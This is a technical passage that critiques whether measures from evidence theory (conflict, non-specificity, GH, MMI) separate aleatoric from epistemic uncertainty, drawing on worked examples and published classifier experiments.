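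| Theft, body (1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | Nobody knows which page is current |
| Coin of unknown bias, with even odds assumed | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ignorance of the bias, and perhaps chance |
| Coin of unknown bias, with all mass on {heads, tails} | 0 bits | 1 bit | Ignorance of the bias, and perhaps chance |
| Coin with two heads or two tails, unknown which | 0 bits | 1 bit | Ignorance only |

Once a fair coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is settled, but the masses are the same as before the toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's account handles this case well. In it, aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when someone knows the true probability of each outcome given a description of the case. A patient either has a disease or doesn't when a doctor takes a scan, but patients with similar scans can differ, so a classifier that uses only the scan has aleatoric uncertainty. That uncertainty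 disappears if a second measurement separates the sick from the healthy, just as looking under the hand removes the uncertainty about the coin.

They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not absolute notions, because they depend on which features, outcomes and models the learner works with. Adding features usually turns some aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more features needs more data. This accounts for the covered coin, but it makes it harder to defend simply matching conflict with aleatoric uncertainty and non-specificity with epistemic uncertainty. Whether 1 bit of conflict is aleatoric depends on the setting, which a mass function does not record.

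The theft is a harder case for the defenders. In body (1), one page of the register lists a and the other lists b, and the office manager could remove all of the conflict, which is one bit, by saying which page is current. If we imagine many offices with one current and one outdated page, an investigator who picks a page will be right half the time, but that chance lies in the investigator's choice and had no part in who opened the safe. Conflicting testimony raises the same problem. When two informants with reliability 0.8 name a and b respectively, their combined evidence has a lower entropy of 0.99 bits. If conflict were aleatoric, the thief's identity would be almost as random as a coin toss.

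Ignorance can also look like conflict when someone expresses it as even odds, since a uniform distribution does not distinguish unknown chances from chances known to be equal. A coin of unknown bias then has 1 bit of conflict, just like a fair coin.

The amount of conflict can even depend on how we describe what we don't know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a cube of unknown size. Suppose its edge is between 1 and 2 centimetres, and we want to know whether it is shorter than 1.5. If we treat all lengths as equally probable, the probability that it is shorter is 0.5, which gives 1 bit of conflict. If we treat all volumes between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres as equally probable, the probability is 0.34 and the conflict is 0.92 bits. We know the same thing about the cube either way, so the difference in conflict can't come from a difference in chance.

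The defenders would agree that this is a misuse of probability, and they recommend using credal sets to express ignorance instead. That is a reasonable rule for reporting evidence, but we cannot tell from the measure of conflict whether someone has followed it.

The last two coins in the table show the opposite problem. One may have any bias, and the other has either two heads or two tails. Tossing the second coin involves no chance, but both coins have the same credal set, which contains every probability of heads from 0 to 1. This is because credal sets are usually convex. The second coin's probability of heads can only be 0 or 1, but a convex set that contains both must also contain every mixture of them. A set containing only 0 and 1 would distinguish the coins, since both of its members have zero entropy. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker accept the convex version and represent the knowledge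 that an outcome lies in a set A by all the distributions that give A probability 1.

Non-specificity is also hard to classify, because epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be reducible and non-specificity sometimes isn't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine that someone might replace a coin between tosses. If this happens before every toss and we know nothing about how the new coins are chosen, we learn nothing about the next coin from past results, and the non-specificity stays at 1 bit however long we watch.

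They also report an argument by Daniel Lassiter about learning from complete ignorance. Suppose we start with every possible prior distribution over the bias of a single coin and update each one on the results. Some priors are so extreme that a thousand tosses hardly move them, so the probability of heads on the next toss can still be almost anything, and non-specificity remains 1 bit. The rule with two imaginary tosses avoids this by leaving out the extreme priors, although it too gives the interval [0, 1] before the first toss. Two people can therefore have the same credal set for the next toss even though one will learn quickly and the other will never learn. Non-specificity in these examples is still lack of knowledge, but we cannot tell from its size how much of it data could remove.

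### Belief or unknown chance

Whether conflict matches aleatoric uncertainty and non-specificity matches epistemic uncertainty depends largely on what we take the masses and the credal set to represent. Abellán and Moral treat masses as degrees of belief about an answer that is already fixed, so they naturally attribute both randomness and non-specificity to lack of knowledge. This contradicts the match, even though Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the measure of non-specificity that Abellán and Moral developed for credal sets. Klir and Parviz similarly describe conflict as being "among evidential claims", and two claims can contradict each other even if nothing random has happened.

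Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, instead interpret a credal set as a set of candidates for an unknown true distribution. The candidates come from a learner they call a Levi agent, after the decision theorist Isaac Levi. The agent keeps every predictor that might be right, and each predictor gives one distribution for the case in question.

If a credal set contains candidates for an unknown chance, non-specificity measures how imprecisely we know that chance, so it is epistemic. When the set contains only the true chance, non-specificity is 0 and conflict is the Shannon entropy of that chance, so the two measures match epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty exactly. If the set also contains other distributions, we don't know the amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

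The true chance may also lie outside the set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which a learner has to classify a new point from a few earlier ones. If the boundary between the classes must be a straight line, every line that fits the data puts the new point in the same class, and non-specificity is 0. If the boundary may also be a quadratic curve, some curves that fit the same data put the point in the other class, and non-specificity rises to 1 bit. The straight-line assumption may be unjustified, and the learner's ignorance about the right type of model does not appear in the credal set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count this model uncertainty as epistemic, but say that people usually ignore it because it is difficult to quantify. So non-specificity can leave out some epistemic uncertainty even when it measures no other kind.

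In the theft example, there is no true chance to estimate, and Denœux's view of the credal set as purely formal seems right. An unknown chance is much more plausible for a classifier trained on a large sample from a stable population. The same software can compute conflict and non-specificity for both problems, but only the classifier's user has any reason to call them aleatoric and epistemic.

### Low conflict as a lower bound

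Defenders of the match have noted one of its awkward consequences. If we know nothing about a coin, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and cannot exceed 1 bit, aleatoric uncertainty must then be 0. Hüllermeier and colleagues call that result "not meaningful", since someone who knows nothing about a coin does not know how random it is either.

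They answer by treating the 0 as a lower bound. If the true chance is among the candidates, its entropy cannot be less than the lower entropy, which they suggest calling "guaranteed aleatoric uncertainty". This also explains why lower entropy can rise when the credal set shrinks, which would be odd for a measure of uncertainty but is normal for a bound that improves as we learn more.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about a method by Senge and colleagues that doesn't use entropy. Each possible probability of heads, θ, has a plausibility, which is its likelihood divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting value. A value of θ above 1/2 supports heads to degree 2θ − 1, and one below 1/2 supports tails to degree 1 − 2θ. Heads is as plausible as the best case that any θ can make for it, where the strength of a case is the smaller of θ's own plausibility and its support for heads.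 The plausibility of tails works the same way. Then

epistemic uncertainty = the smaller of the two plausibilities;

aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − the larger of the two.

For a coin that nobody has tossed, non-specificity is 1 and conflict is 0. After two heads and two tails they are 0.52 and 0.48, and after 49 of each they are 0.18 and 0.82. The coin was equally random throughout, and we only became more certain that it is random, so the early conflict values have to be lower bounds on its randomness.

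This reply works for lower entropy but not for the other common conflict term, upper entropy minus GH. Suppose we know that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.8 and 1. Upper entropy is 0.72 bits and GH is 0.2, which leaves 0.52 bits of conflict. But the coin may have two heads, in which case its tosses involve no chance. This term is therefore not a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman list it as a possible measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

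The reply also explains only values that are too low. Body (1) has a lower entropy of 1 bit, which would guarantee at least 1 bit of chance, but the thief's identity involves none. Assuming even odds out of ignorance gives the same false guarantee for a coin that may have two heads. A lower bound is valid only if the credal set contains the true chance. There is no such chance in the thief's case, and assuming even odds excludes it if the coin has two heads.

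Hüllermeier and colleagues then question whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be added. GH measures imprecision about a probability distribution, whereas Shannon entropy measures randomness in the outcomes, and they see no clear reason why the two should be comparable. They also regard epistemic uncertainty as partly uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty, so the two are not separate parts of one total. They therefore suggest reporting aleatoric uncertainty as an interval, from lower to upper entropy. The width of the interval measures how uncertain we are about the amount of randomness, while GH measures how uncertain we are about the probabilities themselves. This position is much weaker than the claim that conflict and aleatoric uncertainty are the same thing.

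González-García and colleagues build their measures on this idea. They define the aleatoric uncertainty of a single distribution as the probability that the best guess is wrong. For a credal set, they take the whole range of its members' values, because choosing a single number from the range requires an extra decision and loses information. They define epistemic uncertainty as half the largest distance between two members of the set.

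For two outcomes, if the probability of the first lies between a and b, then

smallest aleatoric uncertainty = min(a, 1 − b);

epistemic uncertainty = (b − a)/2;

total uncertainty = min(1 − a, b).

For a fair coin, aleatoric uncertainty is 0.5 and epistemic uncertainty is 0. For a completely unknown coin, aleatoric uncertainty could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and epistemic uncertainty is 0.5. If the probability of heads is only known to lie in [0.3, 0.6], aleatoric uncertainty is between 0.3 and 0.5, and epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. With two outcomes, total uncertainty equals the smallest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic value, which is 0.6 for this interval. Giving aleatoric uncertainty as a range is more honest because it doesn't treat not knowing the chances as if no chance were involved. However, the range is still too wide for a coin known to have either two heads or two tails,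 because its aleatoric uncertainty is certainly 0.

The objection about contradictory informants seems to rest partly on a misunderstanding. Hüllermeier and colleagues say in a footnote that by "conflict" they do not mean inconsistency in the evidence, since they assume that a classifier's predictions are consistent probabilities. They could therefore reply that contradictory informants are outside their subject. But the conflict that Klir and others tried to measure includes contradictory claims, so the match holds only because Hüllermeier and colleagues have narrowed the meaning of "conflict".

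### Sets that are facts

Klir's example of the languages someone speaks shows that a set can have several members without anyone lacking knowledge. Suppose we pick a person at random from an office where half the staff speak only Swahili and the other half speak both Swahili and English, and we know these proportions exactly. If we put mass 1/2 on {Swahili} and 1/2 on {Swahili, English}, GH is 0.5 bits. But the second set completely describes what someone speaks, and no further information would reduce it to one language.

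Inés Couso and Didier Dubois, in *Statistical Reasoning with Set-Valued Data* (2014), call sets of this kind ontic and sets of alternatives epistemic. Focal sets in evidence theory are epistemic by definition, because only one answer in a frame is true. To describe the office correctly, we would treat each combination of languages as a single answer in a larger frame. The evidence is then Bayesian, with 1 bit of conflict and no non-specificity. The example is therefore consistent with the match within evidence theory, but it shows that the logarithm of a set's size measures ignorance only if the set stands for alternatives.

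### Vacuity and dissonance

Some researchers use another pair of terms alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, taken from subjective logic, a relative of evidence theory that Audun Jøsang developed. In subjective logic, an opinion assigns belief to single answers and the remaining mass, called vacuity, to the whole frame. Hofman and colleagues mention in their *probly* paper that one group used subjective logic to present evidential deep learning, a method in which a neural network estimates how much evidence it has for each class.

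With K possible answers and eₖ observations in favour of answer k, let S be the total number of observations plus K. In the version used for neural networks,

belief in k = eₖ/S, and vacuity = K/S.

For a coin, these are the same masses that the rule with two imaginary tosses produces. Dissonance is high when there is a lot of belief and it is evenly balanced between answers. With only two answers, it is twice the smaller belief. (This is not Yager's dissonance, which gives different values.)

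The last two columns below show the most common Bayesian measures for a learner who begins by treating every bias as equally probable. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of a toss averaged over all the biases, with each bias weighted by its current probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the overall prediction minus that average.

| Tosses so far | Vacuity | Dissonance | Aleatoric (average entropy) | Epistemic (remainder) |
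|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 2 heads, 2 tails | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 49 heads, 49 tails | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

Both pairs move in the expected direction as the number of tosses grows, but they start at very different values. Dissonance measures conflict among the observations so far, so it is 0 before the first toss. The aleatoric measure estimates chance from a prior, and it is already 0.72 bits because most of the biases that the learner considers possible would make the tosses fairly random.

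Dissonance need not involve chance either. Suppose two informants name a and two name b. If we count each statement as one observation, the opinion about who did it has the same vacuity and dissonance as the opinion about the coin after four tosses. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Xujiang Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports vacuity and dissonance separately from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. That seems more sensible than treating the two pairs as synonyms, since vacuity and dissonance describe the state of the evidence, while the aleatoric/epistemic distinction is supposed to describe where the uncertainty comes from.

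### Is the aleatoric–epistemic pair too coarse?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself the problem, because researchers need more than two concepts. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after training on unlimited data, the randomness in its training data, the randomness in its test data, or the average entropy in the table above. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, uncertainty about the model's parameters, or the information about those parameters expected, under the model, from one more observation.

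These quantities can be very different. For the coin that nobody has tossed, the average entropy is 0.72 bits, but unlimited tosses would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin is fair and none if it has two heads. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe the average entropy as an estimate of the uncertainty that will remain, and warn that the estimate can be poor when there is little data. The estimate depends on the model's probabilities, which may not match the process that generates the data.

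They propose to start from a decision instead. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing the true value z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) measures how bad each action would be. The uncertainty in a predictive distribution p is the expected loss of the best available action:

h(p) = min over a of the expected value of ℓ(a, z), with z drawn from p.

If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean, and h is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the best choice is p itself, and h is Shannon entropy. If the action is to name one answer and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, h is the probability that the best guess is wrong. This is the aleatoric measure that González-García and colleagues use for a single distribution.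 On this account, people who face different decisions have good reason to use different measures of uncertainty.

To find out how much of the uncertainty is reducible, we have to say what data we could collect and how we would learn from them. A particular observation may increase uncertainty, so Bickford Smith and colleagues average over the data the process might produce. They define the reducible part as the average fall in h after unlimited data, and the irreducible part as what remains. Since nobody has unlimited data in practice, they recommend estimating the reduction from the amount one could actually collect.

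This is why we cannot tell from a mass function whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. A fair coin and body (1) both start with 1 bit of Shannon entropy. If we already know the coin is fair, more tosses would not reduce our uncertainty about the next one, so the whole bit is irreducible. In body (1), asking the office manager one question would remove the whole bit. The masses are identical, and the two cases differ only in what further information is available.

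The decision-based account does not remove the need for non-specificity, though. It starts from a single predictive distribution, and body (2), where both pages list a and b, doesn't provide one until someone decides how to divide the belief between a and b. Dividing it evenly gives 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as in body (1), but loses the fact that the register contained no information about the odds before the calculation even starts.

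## Do the measures work in machine learning?

In experiments with classifiers, the generalised Hartley measure (GH) is good at picking out predictions that are likely to be wrong. It is clearly better at this than the gap between upper and lower entropy, but simpler measures do as well in a tiny fraction of the computing time. No experiment has yet shown that non-specificity measures ignorance and conflict measures chance, because ordinary data sets record neither quantity.

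### From a classifier to a credal set

An ordinary neural network takes a picture and outputs one probability for each class. The simplest way to get a credal set is to train several classifiers with different settings and keep all their outputs instead of averaging them. For example, one classifier might give cat, dog and frog probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The lowest probabilities are 0.3 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog. Calculating GH also requires the lowest probability of each pair, which is 0.9 for "cat or dog" and 0.4 for the other two pairs. The Möbius inverse turns these numbers into masses of 0.3 on cat, 0.3 on dog, 0.1 on frog and 0.3 on {cat, dog}, so GH is 0.3 bits.

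Entropy is lowest at either classifier's own answer, where it is 1.30 bits, and highest halfway between them, where it is 1.37 bits. Conflict is therefore 1.30 bits if we measure it as lower entropy, and 1.07 bits if we measure it as upper entropy minus GH.

Researchers build the credal set in different ways. González-García and colleagues include every mixture of the classifiers' outputs. Other methods keep only the lowest and highest probability of each class and include every distribution within those ranges, which usually gives a larger set. For example, if two classifiers output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the ranges allow (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), although no mixture of the two outputs produces it.

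The choice of classifiers also matters. A method by Löhr and colleagues keeps classifiers whose likelihood (the probability they give to the training labels) is at least some fraction α of the best classifier's. A lower α gives a larger credal set.

Some networks output masses directly. The evidential convolutional network (E-CNN) assigns a mass to each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of ten classes, which would be impossible with 100 classes. The random-set network (RS-NN) instead uses the single classes and a limited number of larger sets, which a clustering method selects in advance. It uses 20 larger sets for ten classes and 200 for 100 classes. To predict a single class, it divides each set's mass equally among the set's members.

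Converting an ensemble's predictions to masses can produce negative masses, which doesn't happen in the cat and dog example. Suppose three classifiers each give probability 0 to a different class and 1/2 to each of the other two. The lowest probability is 0 for every class and 1/2 for every pair, so the Möbius inverse puts 1/2 on each pair and −1/2 on the whole frame. GH is 0.71 bits. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, Manchingal and colleagues set negative masses to zero. Here the remaining masses would add up to 1.5, and non-specificity would more than double to 1.5 bits. Rescaling the masses to sum to 1 would lower it to 1 bit, which is still above 0.71.

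### What the usual tests measure

Most studies test a measure of uncertainty by letting the classifier abstain. They rank the test inputs by uncertainty, discard the most uncertain ones step by step, and record the accuracy on the rest. With a good measure, the accuracy rises quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate (the fraction of inputs discarded), which is the accuracy averaged over all rejection rates.

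This test depends only on how a measure ranks the inputs. Doubling or squaring every value of GH would leave the curve unchanged, so a good result cannot confirm that a value such as 0.3 bits is correct. A measure also scores well for finding likely errors whatever their cause. A classifier can be wrong because it has seen too few similar examples or because the outcome is partly random, and abstaining helps equally in both cases.

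Another common test mixes familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of textures for a network trained on objects. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar input ranks as more uncertain than a random familiar one. This comes closer to testing epistemic uncertainty, since the network lacks knowledge about the new inputs. But nobody knows how much it lacks, and a measure can score well by responding to anything unusual in the image.

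We cannot observe aleatoric uncertainty in either test, because an ordinary data set has one label per input. Seeing a single label of "cat" is like seeing a coin land heads once. We cannot tell from it whether the probability was 0.5 or 1.

### Earlier work on ensembles

Shaker and Hüllermeier used the abstaining test in 2021 to compare Bayesian and credal treatments of ensembles. A year later, Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker criticised both ways of splitting upper entropy. According to González-García and colleagues, the three objected to assuming without good reason that the parts must add up, and showed that some of the resulting measures violate reasonable requirements. The measures they considered best justified work only for two classes. One of these is the width of the interval of admissible probabilities.

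In 2023, Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier examined whether the volume of the credal set is a good measure of uncertainty when there are more than two classes, and found that it has limited use. Chau and colleagues left volume out of their experiments for this reason, adding that the calculation becomes unreliable as the number of classes grows. Abellán and Moral had earlier objected that a flat set has no volume, which is also a serious problem for ensembles. With ten classifiers and 100 classes, the mixtures of the classifiers' predicted distributions span at most nine dimensions of a 99-dimensional space, so their volume is always zero.

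### Penalising non-specificity

Manchingal and colleagues use GH to choose between classifiers. Their score for a prediction is

distance from the truth + λ × non-specificity,

averaged over the test set, with low scores better. The distance is minus the logarithm of the probability that the nearest corner of the credal set gives to the true class. If that corner is exact, this probability is the plausibility of the true class, so the distance equals the weight of conflict that Yager took from Shafer, here between the prediction and certainty about the truth.

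The user chooses λ. Manchingal and colleagues suggest a low value for a system that can abstain, such as one that classifies crop diseases from drone images and passes doubtful cases to a person. They suggest a high value for a self-driving car, which has to act.

They trained each type of network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They also trained all except E-CNN on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, converted from natural logarithms to bits. The maximum non-specificity for ten classes is 3.32 bits.

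| Classifier | Accuracy | Distance | Non-specificity | When right | When wrong | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 93.8% | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.26 | 0.60 |
| RS-NN | 93.0% | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Bayesian network | 89.2% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| CreINN, a network that outputs probability intervals | 88.4% | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 2.29 | 0.94 |
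| E-CNN | 83.5% | 0.28 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.60 |
| Evidential deep learning | 59.1% | 0.003 | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.27 |

For four of the six classifiers, non-specificity is several times higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, as a user would want. The other two each give almost the same value for every image. E-CNN's non-specificity is 2.32 bits, the value for a plain set of five classes, with a standard deviation across images of only 0.004 bits. The evidential network's output is close to total ignorance even when its prediction is correct.

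Part of the difference between classifiers comes from how Manchingal and colleagues built the credal sets. They drew 100 distributions each from the Bayesian and evidential networks but had only 15 from the ensemble. An extra distribution can lower a class's minimum probability but never raise it, so drawing more tends to increase non-specificity.

When λ is 0.9 or below, the ensemble has the best score of the six. When λ is 1, RS-NN is best with 0.587 bits, followed by the Bayesian network with 0.590 and the ensemble with 0.599. These differences are too small to mean much, because RS-NN's score varies widely between images and its average over 10,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.03 bits.

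The score has a more serious problem at low values of λ. A classifier that had learned nothing and output "it could be anything" for every image would have a distance of 0 and a score of 3.32λ, or 0.33 bits when λ is 0.1. That beats the Bayesian network (0.37), E-CNN (0.51) and RS-NN (0.58). The evidential network comes close to giving this output for every image, and it ranks third of six at this λ with an accuracy of 59%.

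High values of λ have the opposite fault. On CIFAR-100 with λ at 1, the ensemble scores 4.62 bits with 74.1% accuracy, while CreINN gets a better (lower) score of 4.00 with only 44.3% accuracy. Averaging the ensemble's predictions into one distribution improves its score to 1.53, because non-specificity is then 0. An averaged prediction has the best score at λ = 1 on all three data sets. Manchingal and colleagues left such predictions out of their main rankings to make the effect of λ easier to see.

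RS-NN does well at high λ because it is precise, but it is also precise when it is wrong, so I would not choose a classifier for a self-driving car by its precision. RS-NN's average distance for wrong answers on CIFAR-10 is 8 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.4% for the true class, and its non-specificity is only 0.11 bits.

MNIST gives a similar pattern, with the ensemble best at low values of λ and RS-NN at high ones.

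Manchingal and colleagues also tried replacing GH with the gap between upper and lower entropy. The gap was large for both right and wrong predictions, while GH separated them more clearly. The comparison is not quite fair, because they used a different credal set for each measure. They calculated the gap from the range of probabilities for each class, and GH from the lowest probabilities of selected sets of classes.

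### Cheaper rivals to GH

Chau and colleagues start from a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. We choose some functions that attach a number to each class, calculate each function's expected value under both distributions, and take the largest difference. To compare lower probabilities in the same way, they replace the expected value with the Choquet integral. For a function f and a lower or upper probability ν, this is

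min f + ∫ ν(f ≥ t) dt, from t = min f to t = max f.

Suppose f gives 3 points for a cat, 1 for a dog and 0 for a frog. In the example with two classifiers, the lowest probability is 0.9 for "at least 1 point" and 0.3 for "3 points", so the integral is 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.5. With the highest probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6, the integral is 2.1. These are also the expected values under the two classifiers' answers.

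The largest difference between two such integrals is an integral imprecise probability metric. Applied to the highest and lowest probabilities of a single credal set, it becomes a measure of epistemic uncertainty called maximum mean imprecision, or MMI. In their experiments, Chau and colleagues use functions that are 1 on some set of classes and 0 elsewhere, which gives

MMI = max over A of [highest p(A) − lowest p(A)].

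This is the width of the widest probability interval for any proposition. It is 0.3 for the two classifiers. In the theft from the safe, it is 1 both for body (2), where the register leaves two suspects, and for total ignorance about all four, whereas GH is 1 bit in the first case and 2 bits in the second.

With two classes, MMI and GH are equal, because the width of the interval is the mass on the pair and log₂ 2 is 1. Chau and colleagues mention that Hoarau and colleagues found a perfect correlation between the two measures in this case, which follows from that equality.

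Chau and colleagues also give an upper bound that is quick to calculate:

MMI ≤ 1 − Σ lowest p(x), over all classes x.

For a mass function, the right side is the total mass on sets with more than one member, which is GH with every positive log₂ |A| replaced by 1.

They tested these measures on four classification tasks with 7, 10 or 100 classes, using two tabular data sets and the two CIFAR image data sets. Each credal set came from ten classifiers with different settings, which were random forests for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. They repeated every experiment ten times. In the abstaining test, MMI and its bound performed almost identically to GH, and all three did better than the entropy gap. With 100 classes, they calculated only the bound and the entropy gap, and the bound again did better. On a small data set about wines, MMI and GH were highly but not perfectly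 correlated, while the entropy gap was much less correlated with MMI.

They suggest that MMI and GH perform alike because both satisfy the same six axioms, but this is doubtful. Two of those axioms concern pairs of questions, and a test with one label per input has no such pairs. The version of MMI in the experiments also fails one of these two axioms on some credal sets. For example, if two fair coin tosses have an unknown connection, "the tosses match" can have any probability from 0 to 1, so MMI is 1 for the pair and 0 for each toss. A simpler explanation is that both measures grow with the disagreement between classifiers, wherever that disagreement lies.

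### Sixty-four data sets

González-García and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty as half the largest distance between two members of the credal set. The distance between p and q is ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, which is quick to calculate. They prove that their measure is half of MMI, so the two measures always rank inputs in the same order.

The result also lets us calculate MMI for an ensemble by comparing its members two at a time, which takes 45 comparisons for ten classifiers. This avoids the need to check 2¹⁰⁰ sets for 100 classes, which is why Chau and colleagues describe MMI as intractable. GH has no such shortcut. Each mass is a sum over all the subsets of its set, so a straightforward program takes about 3ᴷ steps for K classes, or 59,049 for ten classes and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100.

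In the example with two classifiers, the best guess is wrong with probability 0.4 under either classifier's prediction and 0.55 under the average of the two. The aleatoric measure is the range of error probabilities, here 0.4 to 0.55. Total uncertainty is 0.7 because no class has a lowest probability above 0.3.

Their main experiment uses 64 datasets from the KEEL repository. For each, they trained ten random forests on 70% of the examples, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits. The table gives the average area under the accuracy curve and the share of steps at which rejecting more inputs did not reduce accuracy. The times are for the whole test set.

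| Intended to measure | Measure | Area, up to 10 classes | Steps without a fall | Time | Area, over 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | GH | 87.1 | 65.9% | 8.7 s | not calculated |
| Epistemic | Upper minus lower entropy | 79.5 | 46.7% | 9.3 s | 84.5 |
| Epistemic | Half the largest distance | 86.8 | 64.6% | 0.004 s | 89.8 |
| Aleatoric | Upper entropy minus GH | 83.8 | 52.4% | 18.1 s | not calculated |
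| Aleatoric | Lower entropy | 89.2 | 77.6% | 0.001 s | 92.9 |
| Aleatoric | Range of error probabilities | 89.2 | 77.6% | 0.3 s | 92.9 |
| Total | Upper entropy | 88.4 | 73.0% | 9.3 s | 90.6 |
| Total | Distance from certainty | 88.6 | 73.2% | 0.001 s | 91.0 |

GH ties with the distance measure, since their difference of 0.3 points is well below the standard error of about 1.5, but GH takes about 2,000 times as long. GH beats the entropy gap by 7.6 points. Only five of the data sets have more than ten classes, so the last column is less reliable. The MMI paper's three authors all worked on this study too, and it follows the same design, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

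The entropy gap probably does badly because it depends on where a probability interval lies as well as on its width. If an ensemble gives one of two classes a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is 0.03 bits, but if the interval is 0.8 to 1, the gap is 0.72 bits. A classifier that uses the gap would therefore reject the input with the 0.8 to 1 interval first, although its chance of error is at most 20%, compared with about 50% for the other input. On the 59 data sets with up to ten classes, rejecting more inputs by the entropy gap reduced accuracy at more than half of the steps.

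The two measures obtained by subtraction are the worst in their groups, which supports González-García and colleagues' decision to avoid subtraction. The evidence for reporting a range is weaker. To rank inputs, González-García and colleagues sort by the lower end of the range and use the upper end only to break ties. The test therefore depends almost entirely on the lower end, which is the error probability according to the most confident classifier. Ranking inputs this way works no better than ranking them by lower entropy.

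All these measures depend on the ensemble having no bad members. González-García and colleagues added a classifier that assigns every image to the same class with certainty. Their total and epistemic measures then came close to their maximum for nearly every image, and rejecting uncertain images reduced accuracy. The few images with lower values were those where the good classifiers gave some probability to the bad classifier's class. The addition affected the older measures less.

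### Do the results separate chance from ignorance?

In the KEEL experiment, the measures of aleatoric uncertainty work best for deciding when to abstain. This is reasonable, since a prediction near even odds is often wrong. But it means that GH's good result is no evidence that GH measures ignorance, because lower entropy, which nobody intends as a measure of ignorance, does better on the same test.

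Active learning should be a better test, because the learner chooses which examples to have labelled and epistemic uncertainty is supposed to show where new labels will help most. Hofman and colleagues tested this on two tabular datasets, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of ten rounds. Total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty. The strongest methods only corrected the probabilities of a single classifier, so they could represent aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. No method beat an ordinary network when the examples to label were those whose two most probable classes were closest in probability. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty again did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty.

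Hofman and colleagues suggest that examples near the boundary between classes are useful to learn from even though their labels are uncertain. They also point out that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be poor even if the idea behind them is right.

The same benchmark gives more encouraging results for unfamiliar images. When networks were trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), ensembles and the credal method based on relative likelihood clearly beat a single network at detecting textures and unfamiliar plants and animals. Evidential networks were among the worst at this task. A single network was hard to beat at deciding when to abstain on familiar images. These results fit the idea that disagreement between classifiers reflects missing knowledge. But the best methods included both credal sets and ordinary distributions over classifiers, so the results do not favour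 non-specificity in particular.

One result in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal's doctoral thesis, fits the match less well. When an image of a handwritten 3 is rotated, the entropy of RS-NN's prediction stays low up to 30 degrees in either direction and is high beyond that. Manchingal and colleagues treat this entropy, calculated after dividing each set's mass equally among its members, as aleatoric uncertainty. But rotating the image does not make its label more random. The entropy is high because the network has not learned to read digits at those angles, so here it reflects epistemic uncertainty.

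The thesis also finds that entropy is strongly related to a network's confidence, while non-specificity is barely related to it. The two measures therefore give different information, but this does not show that one measures chance and the other ignorance.

Hofman and colleagues come closest to showing the expected pattern, in an illustration with a stream of data. When a new kind of input suddenly appears, epistemic uncertainty rises briefly, then falls as the learner sees more examples, while aleatoric uncertainty stays high because the labels are noisy. This is a single illustration, and they do not use it to compare GH with other measures.

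Data sets with many labels per image offer a more direct check. CIFAR-10H records the labels that many people gave each CIFAR-10 test image. Hofman and colleagues treat the label proportions as an estimate of the true distribution and check whether a credal set contains it. Larger sets are more likely to contain it, so the researchers also report the size of the sets.

Even here, the proportions may not measure chance. If half the people say "cat" and half say "dog", the photograph still shows one animal, and they disagree because the image is too blurred. Hofman and colleagues count this disagreement as part of the process that generates the labels, which makes it aleatoric for a classifier that has to predict them. If the goal is to identify the animal, though, the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

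A stronger test with such data would be to retrain the same classifiers on more and more examples and check whether non-specificity falls towards zero while lower entropy approaches the entropy of the votes. None of these studies reports that experiment.
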